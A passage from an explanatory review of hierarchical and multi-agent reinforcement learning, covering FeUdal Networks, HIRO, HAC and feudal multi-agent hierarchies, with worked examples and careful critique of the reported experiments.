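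These subtasks had to end on events instead of states. Parts kept arriving and machines kept working while a vehicle drove, so the factory could look the same after a delivery as before it. A delivery therefore ended when the vehicle unloaded the part.

A flat learner would have to distinguish about 2³⁰ states, roughly a billion. With irrelevant details removed, delivering material to a workstation involves only about 2¹³ states, and collecting an assembly about 2¹². The joint values offset part of this reduction, since three teammates with eight subtasks each can be doing 512 combinations of subtasks.

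Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan compared Cooperative HRL with "selfish" learners, which used the same task graph but ignored each other. The selfish vehicles learned slightly faster at first. Then their throughput began to fluctuate and settled significantly below that of Cooperative HRL, because several vehicles would choose the same subtask and all but the first had to wait for space at the station. The gap was wider with slower vehicles, which makes sense because a wasted trip then takes longer.

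This comparison is the most informative of the set because the two teams had the same task graph and number of vehicles, and differed only in whether agents knew about each other's subtasks. It uses averages of five runs in one simulated factory.

Cooperative HRL also beat three common factory dispatch rules: serve the oldest request first, go to the longest queue, or go to the nearest station. When the researchers made the navigation subtasks cooperative as well, learning slowed considerably and throughput did not improve. Agents have little to coordinate on one-way tracks, so this result supports putting coordination high in the graph only where agents rarely get in each other's way. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan expect the opposite when, for example, ten robots try to leave a small room at once.

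The most dramatic result is weak evidence about teamwork because it compares single learners. With room for just one part in each buffer, a flat Q-learner reached a throughput of only 0.07 after 70,000 seconds of simulated time, against 2.6 for a single vehicle with the task graph. The smaller buffers reduce the flat state space to about 3.7 million states by the same method of counting, but that is still a huge table to fill in one entry at a time. The result shows that plain Q-learning performs badly on a problem of this size, but not how a flat learner that generalises between similar states would have done.

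### Paying to communicate

The approach so far assumed that broadcasts were free, reliable and instant. In *Learning to Communicate and Act using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan no longer assumed they were free. They added a layer to the task graph just below each cooperative level, with two options, Communicate and Not-Communicate.

Before choosing a subtask, an agent compares the expected value of communicating, minus a penalty for doing so, with the expected value of staying silent. If communicating looks better, it asks all its teammates what they are doing and chooses using its table of joint values. Otherwise it uses a table that leaves teammates out, as a selfish learner would. It learns both tables from experience, updating each when it uses that option.

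The test put two taxis on Dietterich's grid, with new passengers appearing continually. The number of values to learn shows what coordination costs:

| Method | Values for both taxis |
|---|---|
| Flat | 2,560,000,000 |
| Selfish, with task graph | 271,790 |
| Cooperative HRL | 1,459,630 |
| With communication choices | 1,869,230 |

Including information about one teammate made the tables more than five times as large as the selfish taxis' tables, though still far smaller than the flat table. When communication was free, taxis using either cooperative method carried more passengers and kept them waiting less than the selfish taxis did. The version with communication choices learned more slowly because it had more to learn, but it eventually reached the same level.

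Coordination mattered most when passengers were scarce. Two selfish taxis would sometimes drive to the same station, and the second would leave empty. When passengers arrived often, there was a good chance that a new one would appear before the second taxi did, so the mistake did little harm.

The researchers then set the penalty for communicating at 0, 1, 5 and 10. As it rose, throughput and waiting times moved towards those of the selfish taxis. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan conclude that the agents had learned to stop communicating when the penalty was too high. They are probably right, but they infer this from the taxis' performance rather than from a count of messages.

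An agent in this system consults either all of its teammates or none. If it could choose which ones to consult, the number of options would roughly double with each agent added, so the researchers suggest grouping teammates by role to limit the options. They see the task graph as a more basic limitation, because all the agents must share one and the method succeeds only if a person has designed it well. They therefore call it essential to find ways to derive the subtasks automatically.

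## How can a manager learn subgoals that nobody wrote down?

Before deep learning, researchers often looked for subgoals in records of an agent's behaviour. Good candidates were bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms. Klissarov and colleagues describe a 2001 method by McGovern and Barto that scores a state highly if it appears in many successful attempts and few failed ones, then uses the highest-scoring states as subgoals. This works when an agent can count its visits to each state, but in a video game or on a walking robot almost no state occurs twice.

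Neural networks can handle such inputs because they generalise between similar states. At first, people still chose the subgoals. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and avoid traps to reach a key before scoring any points. In 2016 Kulkarni and colleagues built a two-level learner for the game, called h-DQN, whose manager chose among landmarks such as the key. According to *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025), this greatly improved exploration, but experts had to mark the landmarks' pixels. The systems below don't need hand-marked landmarks.

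### A subgoal as a direction

FeUdal Networks, or FuN, is a single neural network with a manager module and a worker module. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following steps, which the network repeats each time it acts:

1. A shared module converts the screen image into a list of numbers.
2. The manager converts this list into a vector s, its own description of the situation. Nobody specifies what the entries mean. The space of all such vectors is called a *latent* state space.
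3. The manager outputs a subgoal g, a vector of length 1 in the same space. It is an instruction to move the latent state in that direction over the next c steps. In the experiments c was 10.
4. The worker adds up the most recent subgoals and compresses the sum into 16 numbers. From the screen, it also computes 16 numbers for each possible action. Multiplying the two sets gives each action a score, and the scores give the probabilities of the actions.

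The compression in step 4 has no constant term. If it had one, the worker could learn to produce the same 16 numbers for every subgoal, and so ignore the manager.

FuN's manager issues a new subgoal at every step, so it is slow only in a loose sense. Each subgoal has a ten-step horizon, and summing the subgoals makes the instructions change gradually. The manager's memory also changes slowly because it is a variant of the LSTM, a standard network with memory, in which ten groups of memory cells take turns updating.

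The usual way to train such a network would be to let the worker's errors adjust everything, including the subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against this because the subgoals would then be internal numbers with no meaning of their own. They train the two modules separately. The worker's intrinsic reward at time t is

r(t) = (1/c) Σ cos( s(t) − s(t−i), g(t−i) ), summed over i = 1, …, c

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The formula compares each recent subgoal with the direction the state has moved since the manager issued it.

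The manager learns from the task reward. Its update moves the network's parameters along

A(t) ∇ cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the manager's parameters and A(t), the *advantage*, is the discounted task reward that followed minus what the manager's critic had predicted. If things went better than predicted, the subgoal turns towards the direction in which the state actually moved. If they went worse, it turns away.

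Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the horizon c is 2. The state starts at (0, 0), moves to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). The manager's first subgoal is (1, 0), or east, and its second is (0, 1), or north. From the time of the first subgoal, the state moves by (3, 4) in total, and the cosine between that movement and east is 3/5 = 0.6. From the time of the second, it moves by (0, 4), which is north, so the cosine is 1. The worker's reward is the average of the two cosines, 0.8. The reward would be the same if every movement were ten times as long, because only direction affects the cosine.

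Suppose the discounted task reward was 3 and the critic had predicted 1, so the advantage is 2. The state moved in a direction 53 degrees north of east. If the angle of the first subgoal were the manager's only parameter, the gradient of the cosine would be sin 53° = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the subgoal would turn north by 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16 radians, or about 9 degrees. If the critic had predicted 5, the advantage would have been −2 and the subgoal would have turned about 9 degrees south.

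The manager learns from where the worker went, even if it had sent the worker somewhere else. The 1992 maze learner discarded experience in which the worker missed its subgoal. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify their rule by assuming that the worker's movements scatter evenly around the direction of the subgoal. This assumption is poor at first, but the worker's reward makes it more accurate as training continues.

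FuN also relaxes reward hiding, since its worker maximises the task reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward.

### What FuN gained, and from what

The main baseline was a flat LSTM agent with about as many parameters and the same actor-critic training. For each method the researchers ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the best five.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, FuN cleared the first room in under 200 million observations. The flat agent needed more than 300 million, then made no further progress until about 900 million. FuN went on to several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points, compared with 400 for clearing the first. Two of the screens that best matched FuN's subgoals roughly coincided with the ladder and the key, landmarks that h-DQN's designers had chosen by hand.

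Results on ten other Atari games were mixed. FuN was far ahead on five, including *Frostbite*, where it scored seven times as high as the other agents. It tied on two, and a flat agent won on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. The researchers suggest that distant rewards matter little in *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, where a flat agent that discounted future rewards more heavily did best.

FuN also learned faster and scored higher on four memory tasks in 3D mazes. In one, the agent must find a hidden platform in a round pool, then find it again from new starting points. FuN learned to search along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre, while the flat agent circled at roughly the same radius wherever the platform was.

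The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system:

| Change to FuN | Result |
|---|---|
| Worker's errors train the subgoals, no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| Ordinary policy gradient for the manager | Much worse |
| Subgoals are fixed points in latent space, not directions | Much worse |
| Worker receives only the intrinsic reward | Worse, but better than the three above |
| Ordinary LSTM as the manager's memory | Failed |
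| Horizon of 1 step instead of 10 | Worse, but less so than most other changes |

The last row casts doubt on the idea that FuN works because its manager looks far ahead. Training the two levels on different objectives seems to matter more. The flat agent also learned from shorter sequences of 40 or 100 steps, compared with FuN's 400, though it did worse with 100 than with 40. These results therefore don't establish how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy itself.

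A further test supports Dayan and Hinton's hope that skills would transfer. The researchers trained agents with every action repeated four times, then had them choose an action on every frame. After they stretched the manager's horizon and memory fourfold, the transferred FuN agents learned faster than both flat agents transferred in the same way and agents that started from scratch.

### A subgoal as a change in what the robot observes

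FuN needs a lot of experience, partly because it learns *on-policy*, from what its current policy has just done. An *off-policy* method can store old experience and reuse it many times, but in a hierarchy this experience becomes outdated as the worker changes. If the order "six steps forward" led to a certain place when the experience was recorded, the same order may lead the present worker somewhere else.

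HIRO, the system that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, corrects old records to fit the present worker. It also has no latent space. The manager sees the raw observations, such as a robot's position and joint angles, and every c steps it outputs a desired change in them. Between these decisions a fixed rule updates the subgoal, so that the target stays in the same place as the robot moves:

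g′ = s + g − s′

where s and s′ are the observations before and after a step. The worker's reward is the negative of the distance still to go, −‖s + g − s′‖. If a robot at position 0 has the subgoal +6 and steps forward by 1, the subgoal becomes +5 and the reward is −5. The worker therefore gets useful feedback from its very first step, before the manager has learned anything.

To see how the correction works, suppose the manager chooses a subgoal every two steps. Early in training, it ordered +6 from position 0. The worker took two steps of length 1, so the record is "order +6, arrive at 2". The worker has since improved and covers half the remaining distance at each step. Given +6 now, it would go to 3 and then to 4.5, so the old record no longer shows where that order leads.

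HIRO keeps the record but changes the order in it. It looks for the order that would make the present worker most likely to take the old steps. For each candidate, it computes what the worker would do at the recorded positions, here 0 and 1, and compares this with the recorded actions, which were both 1:

| Candidate order | Present worker's step at 0 | Present worker's step at 1 | Sum of squared differences |
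|---|---|---|---|
| +6 (the original) | 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| +2 (the distance actually covered) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The order with the smallest difference is chosen, so the record becomes "order +2.5, arrive at 2". This is nearly right, since the current worker would go to about 1.9 if given +2.5. In practice, HIRO tries ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random ones scattered around that change.

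Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In the maze task it walks around a U-shaped corridor, in the push task it moves a block out of its way, and in the fall task it pushes a block into a chasm and crosses on top. After 10 million steps, HIRO's success rates, averaged over ten runs, were 99, 92 and 66 per cent respectively. A version with all the FuN features the researchers copied never succeeded at any task. Adding only FuN's learned state space to HIRO also reduced all three success rates to zero.

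This is weaker evidence against FuN than it looks. FuN's code was not available, so the researchers added its main ideas to HIRO but left out FuN's special memory. An ant's observations also include its coordinates, so "three units forward" is already a meaningful instruction. FuN was designed for images, and the difference between two screen images is much less useful as an instruction.

HIRO also involves design choices. In these tests, the researchers restricted subgoals to positions and joint angles and limited how large a change the manager could request.

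Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the push and fall tasks. Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid stale records by training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This gave the best results on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs new skills as it reaches new places.

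### Training as if the worker were already competent

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) handle the changing worker differently in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. Their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), trains each level as if the level below could already reach the subgoals it is given. Each subgoal is a target state, and the level below has at most H attempts to reach it. HAC adds three kinds of altered records to the manager's experience.

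The first, a *hindsight action*, replaces the order with the state that the worker reached. In the example above, the record becomes "order 2, arrive at 2". A perfect worker would have done the same with that order, so the record stays valid even when the real worker's behavior changes. The manager's reward is −1 for each subgoal until it reaches the final goal. This reward does not depend on the worker's route, because nobody knows which route a perfect worker would take.

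The manager may still never reach the final goal. HAC therefore also records each attempt with a *hindsight goal*, replacing the original goal with a state the robot did reach. This gives every attempt at least one success to learn from, and HAC adds these records at the worker's level too. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for flat learners.

With these two tricks, the manager has data only on subgoals that the worker reached within H attempts, so its neural network may assign high values to distant ones. HAC therefore tests some of the subgoals. The worker tries to reach them without its usual random exploration, and if it fails, the manager receives a penalty of −H. If H is 5, the penalty is −5 for a subgoal that fails the test, compared with −1 for an ordinary subgoal.

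Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and simulated robots. Three levels beat two in every task, and two beat a flat learner that also used Hindsight Experience Replay. A two-level HAC clearly beat HIRO on three robot tasks.

But HIRO does not use hindsight goals at either level, so the comparison doesn't show which way of correcting the manager's orders is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) tested both corrections in the same system, on a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning, HIRO's more than HAC's. HAC's advantage over HIRO may therefore have come mostly from its hindsight goals, which help most when rewards are rare.

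### What each kind of subgoal needs, and how it fails

FuN and HIRO use different kinds of subgoal, and the choice affects both the designer's work and the likely failures. The four main kinds overlap somewhat. For example, HIRO's subgoals are changes that can also be described as target states measured from the robot's present position, and FuN's are directions in a latent space.

| Kind of subgoal | What the designer supplies | Typical failures |
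|---|---|---|
| Named subtask | The list, and a test for when each subtask is done | The list lacks a subtask that the job needs; the manager always picks the same one |
| Target state | Which observations count, a measure of distance, a time limit | The target is out of reach, or too close to be useful |
| Direction | A horizon, and a space in which directions mean something | An obstacle is in the way; the worker goes too far |
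| Latent vector | Its size, and a training objective that gives it meaning | Different vectors produce the same behaviour |

Researchers still use named subtasks where people know the job well. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a manager for the cooking game *Overcooked* picks from twelve subtasks, such as "place onion in pot". The last, "waiting/unknown", covers anything the other eleven don't.

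**Unreachable subgoals** are mainly a problem when subgoals are target states, because the manager can choose any point in the space. Attempts to improve the manager can make this worse. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a manager trained to choose safe targets may pick one that is itself safe but lies behind an obstacle. It therefore penalizes the manager for all the danger the worker meets on the way.

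Another remedy is to give the manager its own intrinsic reward. Most methods reward only the worker for getting closer to a subgoal, as *S3* (2026) notes, and leave the manager with a rare task reward. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) adds a bonus for subgoals that are near in a learned space, where distance is meant to reflect how hard a place is to reach, so two points on opposite sides of a wall should be far apart.

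The opposite danger is that the manager sets **trivial subgoals**. If the target is the robot's current position, the worker maximises its reward by standing still, and too large a bonus for nearby subgoals would encourage the manager to set such targets. Some methods therefore look for subgoals of intermediate difficulty. Klissarov and colleagues describe a 2018 method that proposes only goals for which the current policy's expected performance falls between two limits, and a 2021 method that penalises a goal-setter if the learner reaches the goal too quickly. The designer has to choose these limits, and a measure of difficulty that works in one environment may not work in another.

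A subgoal given as a direction has no end point that could be too near or too far, but how long it lasts still has to be chosen. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) deals with this choice in a network that reasons through a sequence of internal states. The worker has no steady course if the direction changes at every step, and it can drift past the useful point if the direction lasts too long.

Collapse is the main risk with latent vectors. The best-known example is the option-critic, a 2017 method that learns a set of options directly from the task reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such training often yields several options that behave almost identically. It can also produce one option that runs for the whole task, or options that last a single step. The task reward doesn't prevent this, since a flat policy can also solve the task. A common remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a small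 penalty for switching options, but the right size varies between environments.

It is also possible to reward a worker for being recognisable. In a 2019 method called *Diversity Is All You Need*, a second network tries to guess from the state s which latent vector z the worker is following. The reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct vector and p is the probability of choosing that vector in the first place. With four equally likely vectors, the worker earns log 4, or about 1.39, if the network is certain and correct, and 0 if it can only guess. This keeps behaviours distinct but does not make them useful. Klissarov and colleagues note that skills learned in such ways tend to cover only a small area.

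A manager can collapse as well, by always giving the same order. *RMTL* (2026), which presents a system for robot manipulation, found it important to freeze the worker's policy for the first 50,000 steps of the manager's training, so that the manager could learn what its orders did before their effects changed. The worker then resumed learning at a reduced rate, which avoided the permanent freeze that had hurt HIRO.

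### Where subgoal discovery stands

Klissarov and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear what makes a good hierarchy. They also point out that in all the feudal methods the manager learns from the task reward, so if that reward is very rare, the manager's subgoals may be no better than random and teach the worker little. Discovering subgoals is easier to justify if the agent will reuse them across many tasks, or if it can start from existing data or a model that already has relevant knowledge.

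One line of work gives the agent a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. Director, a feudal system from 2022, can use its world model to turn the manager's subgoals into images so that people can see them. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) also uses world models, which stay fixed while the subgoals are learned.

Another approach returns to named subtasks but has a language model write them. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), the model reads a description of the environment and proposes several sequences of subgoals, such as "pick up the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal". The system trains an agent on each sequence and keeps the sequence that yields the highest average return. A second model, a vision-language model, then identifies the active subgoal from each image. This replaces the expert who marked the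 pixels for h-DQN, but it requires a full training run for every sequence.

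## How does one manager direct several workers at once?

FuN, HIRO and HAC each control a single body, so their managers decide only what it should do next. A manager with several workers must also decide which worker does what. Ahilan and Dayan studied this problem with Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH). They went back to subgoals that the designer lists in advance, so their manager only has to learn which subgoal to give each worker.

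### Messages that set rewards

Their main test takes place in the multi-agent particle environment, a simulated flat world in which agents move among coloured landmarks. One agent, the speaker, sees the colour of the landmark that the other agent, the listener, must reach, but it cannot move or see the listener. The listener can move and sees where every landmark is, but does not know which one is the target. The speaker sends a message at each of the episode's 25 steps. Without a hierarchy, both agents receive the same reward, the negative of the listener's distance from the target.

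Most flat learners fail at this task, even though the speaker only has to report what it sees. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested several in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, including DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic method in which each agent learns separately. The DDPG speaker ended up repeating one message, and the listener ignored it and went to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the feedback is too inconsistent, because the speaker is penalised even for the right message if the listener goes the wrong way. Their method, MADDPG (multi-agent DDPG), gives each agent a critic that uses every agent's observations and actions during training. With three landmarks, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for DDPG.

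FMH trains the speaker and listener separately, as DDPG does, but gives them different rewards. The speaker becomes the manager and receives the task reward. The listener becomes a worker, and its reward is the negative of its distance from whichever landmark the manager's message selects. Before training, the designer fixes which landmark each message selects. For example, message 1 might always select the red landmark and message 2 the green one.

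Suppose the target is red but the manager sends message 2, and the worker stops 0.1 from green and 1.5 from red. For that step, the worker's reward is −0.1 and the manager's is −1.5. The worker receives only a small penalty because it followed the message well, while the manager receives a larger one for sending the wrong message. With a shared reward, both would have received −1.5.

The manager should be the agent with the key information about the overall task, because only the manager learns from the task reward. It can learn to choose good subgoals only if it observes what makes one subgoal better than another. If the two agents swapped roles, the listener, as manager, would receive a reward that depended on a colour it never saw, and its worker could not move. Ahilan and Dayan therefore suggest that the workers should be agents that have narrower information but can carry out subgoals.

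In principle, an FMH worker can manage workers of its own or report to several managers. The chain of command must not form a loop, because the agents' rewards could then feed back into one another. All the experiments use one manager and one layer of workers.

An FMH manager also has unusual power because it sets its workers' rewards. In *M³RL* (2018), by contrast, the workers are self-interested, and the manager does not know their preferences or skills. It has to offer each worker a contract that combines a goal with a bonus.

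### A game with two right answers

Ahilan and Dayan use a small game to explain how a manager can coordinate a team. Players X and Y choose action A or B at the same time, and they succeed only if they choose different actions. In each cell below, the first number is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

| | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **X plays B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

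Neither player has an action that is always better, because A is right for X only if Y plays B. The game has two good equilibria, in which one player chooses A and the other B, and a poor one, in which both players toss a coin and succeed half the time. The two robots in the corridor faced the same problem when choosing between two bins.

Now X becomes the manager. Before either player acts, X sends Y a goal, which can be g(A) or g(B). If X sends g(A), Y earns 1 for playing A and 0 for playing B, whatever X does. X's own payoffs stay the same, so the game becomes:

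| | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays A** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **X plays B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action pays more no matter what the other player does. A rational player never chooses such an action, so we can delete it:

1. Y earns 1 from A and 0 from B in both rows. B is therefore dominated, and we delete the right-hand column.
2. In the column that remains, X earns 0 from A and 1 from B. A is now dominated for X, and we delete the top row.
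3. The only outcome left is that X plays B and Y plays A, and the team succeeds.

If X sends g(B) instead, then by the same reasoning X plays A and Y plays B. The manager can therefore steer the pair to either good equilibrium. In a game with N players, the manager needs to send N − 1 goals.

The second table also shows reward hiding. If both players chose A, Y would still earn 1 even though the team failed.

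X could have sent a message without changing anyone's payoffs, and Y might have learned to respond to it. But the message "A" could come to mean either "you play A" or "I will play A", and both codes would work equally well. The players would have to coordinate on a code before they could coordinate their actions. In FMH, the designer chooses the code in advance.

The elimination argument assumes that Y knows its payoffs and that X can rely on Y to act on them. Neither is true of agents that have just started to learn.

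### Training the workers first and repeating messages

A manager that learns while its workers are still unskilled may stop assigning the subgoals that are hardest to learn. Ahilan and Dayan therefore train the workers first, for 10 epochs of 1,000 episodes each. The manager sends messages during this period but does not learn, so it chooses each subgoal about equally often and the workers practise them all. This requires a short list of subgoals.

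An untrained manager also changes its instructions at almost every step, so a worker cannot get far towards any landmark and learns little about reaching one. FMH therefore makes the manager repeat each message for eight steps, which leaves it three or four decisions in an episode instead of 25. Without this rule, a manager that picked one of 12 landmarks at random at every step would send the same message eight times in a row about once in 36 million attempts. Eight steps is a long time for these agents because their discount factor was only 0.75, so a reward eight steps away counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

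Ahilan and Dayan tested both devices on a version of the task with 12 landmarks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| FMH without pretraining | Worse than full FMH, but still better than MADDPG and DDPG |
| FMH without repeated messages | About the same as MADDPG |
| FMH with each message sent twice | Much better than without repetition |
| MADDPG with repeated messages | Almost no change |

Repeating messages matters more than pretraining. Repetition alone made no difference to MADDPG, where messages don't affect anyone's reward, and separate rewards without repetition only brought FMH level with MADDPG. FMH's advantage came from combining repetition with separate rewards, so it depends on a hierarchy over time as well as one over agents.

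The order in which the two levels learned fits this account. The worker's reward rose during pretraining and again just afterwards, when the manager began to change its message less often within an episode. Soon after, the manager named the correct target more often, and eventually every time. Ahilan and Dayan take this as evidence that FMH deals with non-stationarity, because the worker became predictable before the manager learned to use it. But pretraining forces the worker to start learning first, so the order alone is not strong evidence.

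### More landmarks and more listeners

The next table gives the average reward per episode after 100 epochs (100,000 episodes) of training. Scores closer to zero are better. When there are several listeners, each has its own target and gets a separate message from the speaker, and the score is the average per listener. The last column is for an agent that ignores all messages and goes to the centre of the landmarks.

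| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Go to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

On the smallest task, FMH and MADDPG score almost the same, but FMH takes 56 epochs to converge, including pretraining, against 24 for MADDPG. The scores are still close with six landmarks, but FMH scores higher when there are 12 landmarks or several listeners. With ten listeners, MADDPG does slightly worse than an agent that goes to the centre without listening.

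With ten listeners, MADDPG had converged on a bad policy by epoch 59, so more training of the same kind would probably not have raised its low score. With 12 landmarks, neither method had converged after 100 epochs. FMH learned faster, scoring −7.79 to MADDPG's −15.96, but MADDPG might have caught up later.

Credit assignment is a plausible reason why extra listeners hurt MADDPG so much. All the agents share one reward, so with ten listeners, each one's progress makes up only a tenth of the total and the other nine can easily mask it. An FMH worker's reward depends on its own distance from its own subgoal, regardless of team size. The manager still has a credit assignment problem, because it receives one reward for ten messages, and six landmarks allow about 60 million combinations of messages. This may be why FMH's own score falls from −7.17 with five listeners to −8.96 with ten, where it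 also failed to converge in time.

Ahilan and Dayan ran MADDPG with ten listeners only three times, versus ten times for the other entries, because training was so slow. Identical listeners shared one network in FMH and in DDPG, but each MADDPG listener had its own. With three listeners, sharing made almost no difference to FMH and helped DDPG slightly, so sharing probably does not explain FMH's lead.

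### Covering targets without colliding

In the speaker-listener tasks, each listener has its own target, so the manager never has to decide who should go where. Ahilan and Dayan designed a second task in which it does. Three workers must cover three targets among six landmarks, and only the manager, which cannot move, can see which landmarks are targets and which are decoys. The workers are large and lose a point when they collide.

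There are 216 ways to send three workers to six landmarks, and only six of them cover all three targets. As in the coordination game, these six are equally good in terms of colour, and the agents need to agree on one. After 150 epochs, FMH covered more than twice as many targets by the end of an episode as MADDPG. The MADDPG and DDPG teams also collided over four times as often as the FMH team.

The result for collisions is harder to interpret. FMH penalizes only the workers that collide, not the manager, while all the agents in the MADDPG and DDPG teams share the penalty. An agent learns much more easily from a penalty for its own collisions than from one for everybody's, so some of the difference may come from how the penalty is assigned rather than from having a manager. Because FMH's workers receive this penalty directly, its reward hiding is also only partial.

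In a variant, the manager directed only two workers and also had to cover a target itself. FMH again outperformed MADDPG and DDPG.

In one variant, one of the manager's three workers weighed half as much as normal, which made it faster, and the other two weighed twice as much. After the team had trained on the general task, Ahilan and Dayan tested it on a layout with two targets close to the workers and one far away. The manager sent the fastest worker to the farthest target in all 10,000 episodes.

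This is good evidence that the manager had learned something about its team. The designer's list gives the landmark each message selects, but not how fast each worker is. The workers couldn't have chosen the assignments either, because each was only trying to reach the landmark it had received. The manager must have learned from the task reward that some assignments worked better than others.

### How much of the gain comes from the hierarchy?

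Ahilan and Dayan limit their claim to cases where the manager has "an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose". This condition matters because the designer's list of subgoals gives FMH knowledge that the flat learners lack. Any of the roughly 479 million ways to pair 12 messages with 12 landmarks would work as a code. MADDPG's speaker and listener must settle on one by trial and error, while FMH's agents start with one.

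The list also determines what the worker practises. It includes exactly the places that could be targets, and the worker can be rewarded at every step for approaching them. Once the worker can follow messages, a manager with one listener only has to match each colour to the right message. By then, most of the original difficulty is gone, much of it removed by the designer.

The list alone cannot explain the results, though, because FMH had the same list when it sent a new message at every step, and it did no better than MADDPG. A useful further test would be to pretrain a flat team's listener on the same code, then give both agents the shared reward. If that team matched FMH, the benefit would come from the code and the pretraining, and separate rewards would be unnecessary after pretraining. If it did worse, that would be much better evidence for the hierarchy.

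Ahilan and Dayan also chose the manager by hand. In their tasks the choice is obvious, since one agent knows the targets and usually cannot move. The choice would be harder if several agents each knew part of the relevant information, or if the workers discovered useful things along the way. Ahilan and Dayan leave open how a manager could give workers an incentive to report such discoveries. Some later systems allow more flexible hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a designer can fix the hierarchy, derive it from the agents' positions, or have the system learn it.

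MADDPG, the strongest flat method in the comparison, dates from 2017. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine flat algorithms, and in most tasks MADDPG did worse than all but one of the others. FMH's lead over MADDPG therefore doesn't show that FMH would beat the best flat methods.

### Correcting old messages

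*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) also makes a learned code easier to learn, but without fixing it in advance. The method is not feudal. It uses centralised training, and the agents share a reward in most of the tasks. But it addresses the same source of non-stationarity, in which a listener learns to follow messages while the speaker is still changing what they mean.

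DDPG and MADDPG, like HIRO, learn from stored experience. Suppose the speaker sends 1 for a red target early in training, and the listener stores the record "heard 1, went to red, good reward". Later, the speaker starts to send 2 for red and 1 for blue. If the listener keeps learning from the old record, it will go to red when it hears 1, which is now wrong.

The correction takes three steps:

1. Look up what the speaker saw at the time, which was a red target.
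2. Use the speaker's present policy to find what it would send now, which is 2.
3. Put that message into the listener's record, which becomes "heard 2, went to red, good reward".

The corrected record is valid because the message affected only what the listener heard, so the rest of the record, including the positions and the reward, can stay the same. A past movement could not be corrected this way, because a different movement would have left the agent somewhere else. The speaker's own record keeps the original message, since the speaker needs to learn from what it actually sent. HIRO instead corrects the sender's records, changing the orders to suit the current receiver.

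In FMH, a message always selects the same landmark, so a worker can still learn from its past attempts to reach that landmark even if the manager now sends the message in different situations. The correction gives flat learners some of this stability, but it requires access to the speaker's policy and observations during training.

Ahilan and Dayan first tested the correction on the speaker-listener task with five landmarks. Plain MADDPG usually got stuck at a score equivalent to reliably reaching four of the five targets. With the correction, the agents reached all five more often, and individual runs suddenly jumped from the four-target score to the five-target score. Ahilan and Dayan think the speaker occasionally finds a better message and then unlearns it, and that the correction lets the listener respond before that happens. An older remedy, which gives the critic a measure of how far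 training had progressed when the agents made each record, did not help.

The plain MADDPG result is surprising because MADDPG scored slightly higher than FMH with one listener and six landmarks in the 2019 experiments. The later experiments used smaller networks, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, and typically ran for about 40,000 episodes instead of 100,000. Either change could explain the difference. The number of landmarks at which MADDPG fails therefore seems to depend partly on its setup, which is another reason to be cautious about its score with 12 landmarks.

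The correction has to account for how messages are transmitted. In a version of the task where a quarter of all messages failed to arrive, the correction still helped when it also dropped a quarter of the new messages. When it delivered all of them, the final result was about as good as plain MADDPG's.

The hardest test had no obvious manager, because no speaker knew the target. There were four colours and three speakers, each of which knew one colour that was not the target. The first speaker could message only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the listener. The second speaker therefore had to tell the third which of six possible pairs of colours to rule out, and the third had to work out the one colour that remained.

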